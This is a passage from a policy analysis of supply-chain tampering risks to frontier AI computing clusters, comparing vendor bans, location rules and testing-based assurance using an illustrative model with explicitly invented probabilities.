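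A well-run frontier cluster keeps its controllers off the internet, so these figures overstate its exposure. But Moore also surveyed more than 120,000 controllers inside company networks and found that 29 percent had a critical flaw. Published source code does not guarantee safety. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed a way to bypass the login in OpenBMC, an open-source controller firmware. In October, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported that an exploit for servers' startup firmware was circulating.

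### Undetected cases

Far more accidental flaws than cases of tampering have been documented, but the record probably exaggerates the difference. Anyone can scan the internet for a known flaw, whereas people usually discover tampering through a leak or a lucky review. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that there are no openly documented cases of malicious hardware backdoors. He adds that hardware companies are much more "tight-lipped" than software companies.

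The public record of tampering also skews toward Western agencies. The NSA's interceptions and the Crypto AG operation are well known because Western documents reached journalists. Chinese intelligence may have tampered as much or far less, and counting public cases can't show which.

This makes it hard to estimate probabilities. *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks* (2020) points out that the usual method of modeling attacks depends on observing real ones, and that a supplier can change the system in ways the model doesn't account for. There are no reliable published probabilities for the six routes, so a calculation has to use invented ones.

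### Adding up the six routes

Invented numbers can still show how the risks combine. Let p1 to p6 be the probabilities that an attacker succeeds through each route at some time during a cluster's life. If the routes are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)(1 − p6)

Suppose the risk is 5 percent from the vendor, 2 percent from an insider at the assembler, 1 percent from a sub-supplier, 1 percent in transit, 2 percent from maintenance and updates, and 20 percent from accidental flaws. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80, or 28.5 percent. The table shows how the total changes if a ban removes the vendor risk, a location rule halves the assembler and transit risks, or better testing and patching halve the risk from flaws.

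| Measure (invented values) | All six routes | Five tampering routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 10.6% |
| Vendor ban | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| Location rule | 27.4% | 9.2% |
| Testing and patching | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| Vendor ban with testing and patching | 15.3% | 5.9% |
| All three | 14.0% | 4.4% |

Better patching reduces the total risk more than twice as much as the ban does, but the ban cuts the risk of tampering almost in half. Before allowing for overlaps, the ban prevents 5 successful attacks per 100 clusters and better patching prevents 10, so the ban prevents more damage if tampering by the vendor is over twice as damaging as an intrusion through a flaw. That is plausible for sabotage, because an operator can usually patch a flaw and remove the intruder, while altered hardware may stay in every rack. It is less plausible for theft, because stolen weights can't be recovered in either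 case.

The ban's benefit also depends on what the operator would otherwise have bought. If a cluster never used the banned vendor, its tampering risk is 24.7 percent with or without the ban. Most large American AI clusters have probably never used Huawei equipment, but many use InnoLight transceivers. The replacement vendor may also add risk. If that risk is 1 percent, the ban reduces tampering risk to 6.8 percent instead of 5.9.

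### Attackers who switch routes

The calculation assumes that attackers give up once a route is closed, but a state that wants to tamper with a particular cluster will probably try another route. Suppose a ban leads it to put more effort into sub-suppliers, raising the risk there from 1 to 3 percent, and into maintenance and updates, raising the risk there from 2 to 4 percent. The overall risk of tampering is then 9.7 percent, and the ban loses about four-fifths of its benefit.

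China can exploit accidental flaws instead of tampering with equipment. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* reports that China's observed use of previously unknown flaws has declined since 2023, while its capacity to find and manage them has grown. The security company interprets this as stockpiling, helped by the 2021 rule that gives the state early access to vendors' flaw reports. The decline could also mean that Chinese hackers have become harder to detect, or that known flaws work well enough, an explanation that Salt Typhoon's success supports.

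Switching to other methods still leaves the attacker worse off. The next patch can remove a software flaw, and recruiting an insider takes time and may fail. A vendor with permanent update access is more dependable, especially for a state that wants to wait for a war before using it. A ban that forces such a state to use less reliable methods has some value even if the number of attempts stays the same.

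### Routes that depend on each other

The formula also holds only if success on one route doesn't affect the chance of success on the others. In practice, the same intelligence service may have people at a vendor, a sub-supplier and a maintenance company. In the extreme case, any attacker able to use a less likely route could also use every more likely one. The total risk of tampering is then 5 percent, the risk of the most likely route, and a ban on the vendor lowers it to 2 percent. The ban removes 3 percentage points instead of 4.7 because some of the attackers who could have used the vendor have another way in.

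Shared ownership of suppliers can also increase the risk. Kieras, Farooq and Zhu (2019), in *RIoTS*, modeled a simplified self-driving car in which some suppliers had a common owner. Every part and supplier had a risk below 3 percent, and the whole system had a risk of about 5.5 percent. Raising one owner's risk to 25 percent increased the car's risk to 28.8 percent, while raising a different owner's risk to the same level left it almost unchanged. These values are illustrative too, but the reason for the difference applies widely: a supplier matters most if its part can cause a failure alone, and much less if the attacker also has to compromise something else.

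A vendor's nationality may matter less to an AI cluster's security than how much of the cluster depends on that vendor. If a trusted company writes the management controller firmware for every server, a single compromise of that firmware could affect them all, while a distrusted company that makes one of several redundant sensors can do little harm. Bans can increase dependence on a single supplier by leaving fewer vendors to choose from.

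### Comparing bans, location rules and assurance

| | Vendor ban | Location rule | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes covered | The vendor and its maintenance staff; sub-suppliers only if the ban extends to parts | Insiders at the assembler, transit, some local suppliers | Accidental flaws, and some tampering on every route |
| Cost | Low if good substitutes exist, high if they don't | New factories and fewer suppliers | Skilled staff, again for every new version |
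| Speed | Days for new models, years for installed equipment | Usually more than a year for a new plant | Hours for a scan, years for a full source-code review |
| Relabeling | Another brand or an unlisted subsidiary sells the product | Final assembly gives foreign parts a new origin | The vendor supplies a clean sample or a special build |
| Typical failure | The attacker gets in through a trusted vendor | An approved plant installs an altered part | Inspectors miss a change, or a later update adds one |

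Location rules are the most expensive way to reduce tampering if they exclude friendly countries. Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026) cites an estimate by the trade group CCIA that the FCC's rules on foreign-made products could cost about $4.4 billion over five years. Its main objection, which is sound, is that a router from an otherwise trusted company in Japan faces the same restriction as one from a company with ties to Beijing, unless its maker gets conditional approval.

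The three measures also differ in how easily a buyer can tell that they have failed. Scanners will eventually report a missed patch. A vendor ban can fail unnoticed for years, because the paperwork remains correct while an attacker attacks through a product from an approved brand. A location rule can fail the same way, since customs papers can accurately describe a server that contains altered firmware.

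### The case for bans

The most persuasive argument for bans comes from a team at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, that tried to avoid one. In The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020), a former official of the agency recalls that the team wrote pages of security measures to stop a capable state from getting into 5G networks through a vendor, and concluded that it had failed. Urgent Communications' *How Australia came to ban Huawei*, citing a book by the journalist Peter Hartcher, adds that after eight months the team still saw no way to prevent Beijing from having the equipment shut down.

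Inspectors can examine existing code, but they can't check updates that haven't been written or know what a government will order next year. Britain's inspectors had trouble even with existing software. The former official warned that customers were "one update away from being owned", and doubted that reviewers would catch well-made malware when the network was down and customers were demanding service.

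A ban also makes hacking harder for the attacker. The official considers access the hardest part of hacking, and a vendor that maintains the equipment already has it. After a ban, the attacker has to regain that access by finding flaws or recruiting people.

One objection to bans is that much of the tampering risk applies to every vendor. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, argues in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2019) that buyers have to trust their suppliers completely and can't verify that they deserve it. If so, a ban only changes whom the buyer has to trust.

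A stronger objection is that a frontier cluster differs from a phone network. Carriers often let vendors maintain equipment across a whole country, and an outage affects the public within minutes. A cluster's operator can refuse remote maintenance, try an update on a few racks and wait before installing it elsewhere. These precautions won't reveal code that stays inactive until a war, but they make the vendor's access much less useful for spying. The Australian conclusion therefore applies more to sabotage of a cluster than to theft from it.

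### The case for assurance

Bans on Chinese vendors could not have stopped several documented attacks, because the equipment or software came from Juniper, Cisco or AMI. A security executive interviewed by The Cipher Brief asked why operators don't screen everything that goes into critical networks, whether Huawei or anyone else made it. The executive's company sells such screening, but the suggestion makes sense for accidental flaws, because a scan can find known flaws in any brand and the operator can check afterwards that the patch worked.

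Assurance is much less reliable against a skilled person who wants to hide something. Juniper's software passed certification, and tests of its output could not reveal the altered number. For this reason, testing and patching do not reduce tampering in the invented example. In practice, good inspectors would reduce it somewhat, particularly against careless attackers, but nobody can say by how much.

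*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that hardware backdoors need not be a concern in most security situations, but become highly relevant when the adversary is one of the most capable states. It also raises the possibility that several layers of standard security could be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure. If so, the main question would be what a compromised part could do, rather than whether a part is compromised.

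### Combining the measures

Operators can choose different restrictions for different components. A vendor ban makes the most sense for products that accept updates or control other machines, such as switches and management controllers, because an inspection of these can become outdated overnight. It makes less sense for bare circuit boards, which don't change after delivery. A location rule is most useful for plants that load firmware, provided the customer sends inspectors there.

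Thiergart and colleagues combine supplier reviews with sample tests of accelerators. The review can exclude a company because of the pressure it might face, and the tests can catch a bad product from a company that passed the review, but neither deals with later updates.

Britain's short-lived policy of early 2020 combined a cap on Huawei's share of 5G networks with continued inspection. The former Australian official objected that setting a cap amounts to admitting that inspection can't fully deal with the risk. That is true, but a cap also reduces how much of a network one vendor could switch off. It would do little to prevent theft from an AI cluster, since a spy needs access at only one well-chosen point.

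Containment reduces the risk of theft whichever route the attacker uses. A thief has to get into the cluster and then get the weights out, so the two probabilities multiply. If isolation and limits on outgoing data leave an intruder one chance in ten of getting the weights out, the invented 28.5 percent risk becomes a 2.8 percent risk of theft. That is lower than the 14 percent that remains after combining a ban, a location rule and better patching. Because this protection depends heavily on the device that enforces the limit, operators should choose its maker carefully and inspect it most thoroughly. Containment doesn't stop a saboteur whose hidden trigger needs no outside signal, so the operator has to exclude suspicious parts or have enough spares from other makers to keep running.
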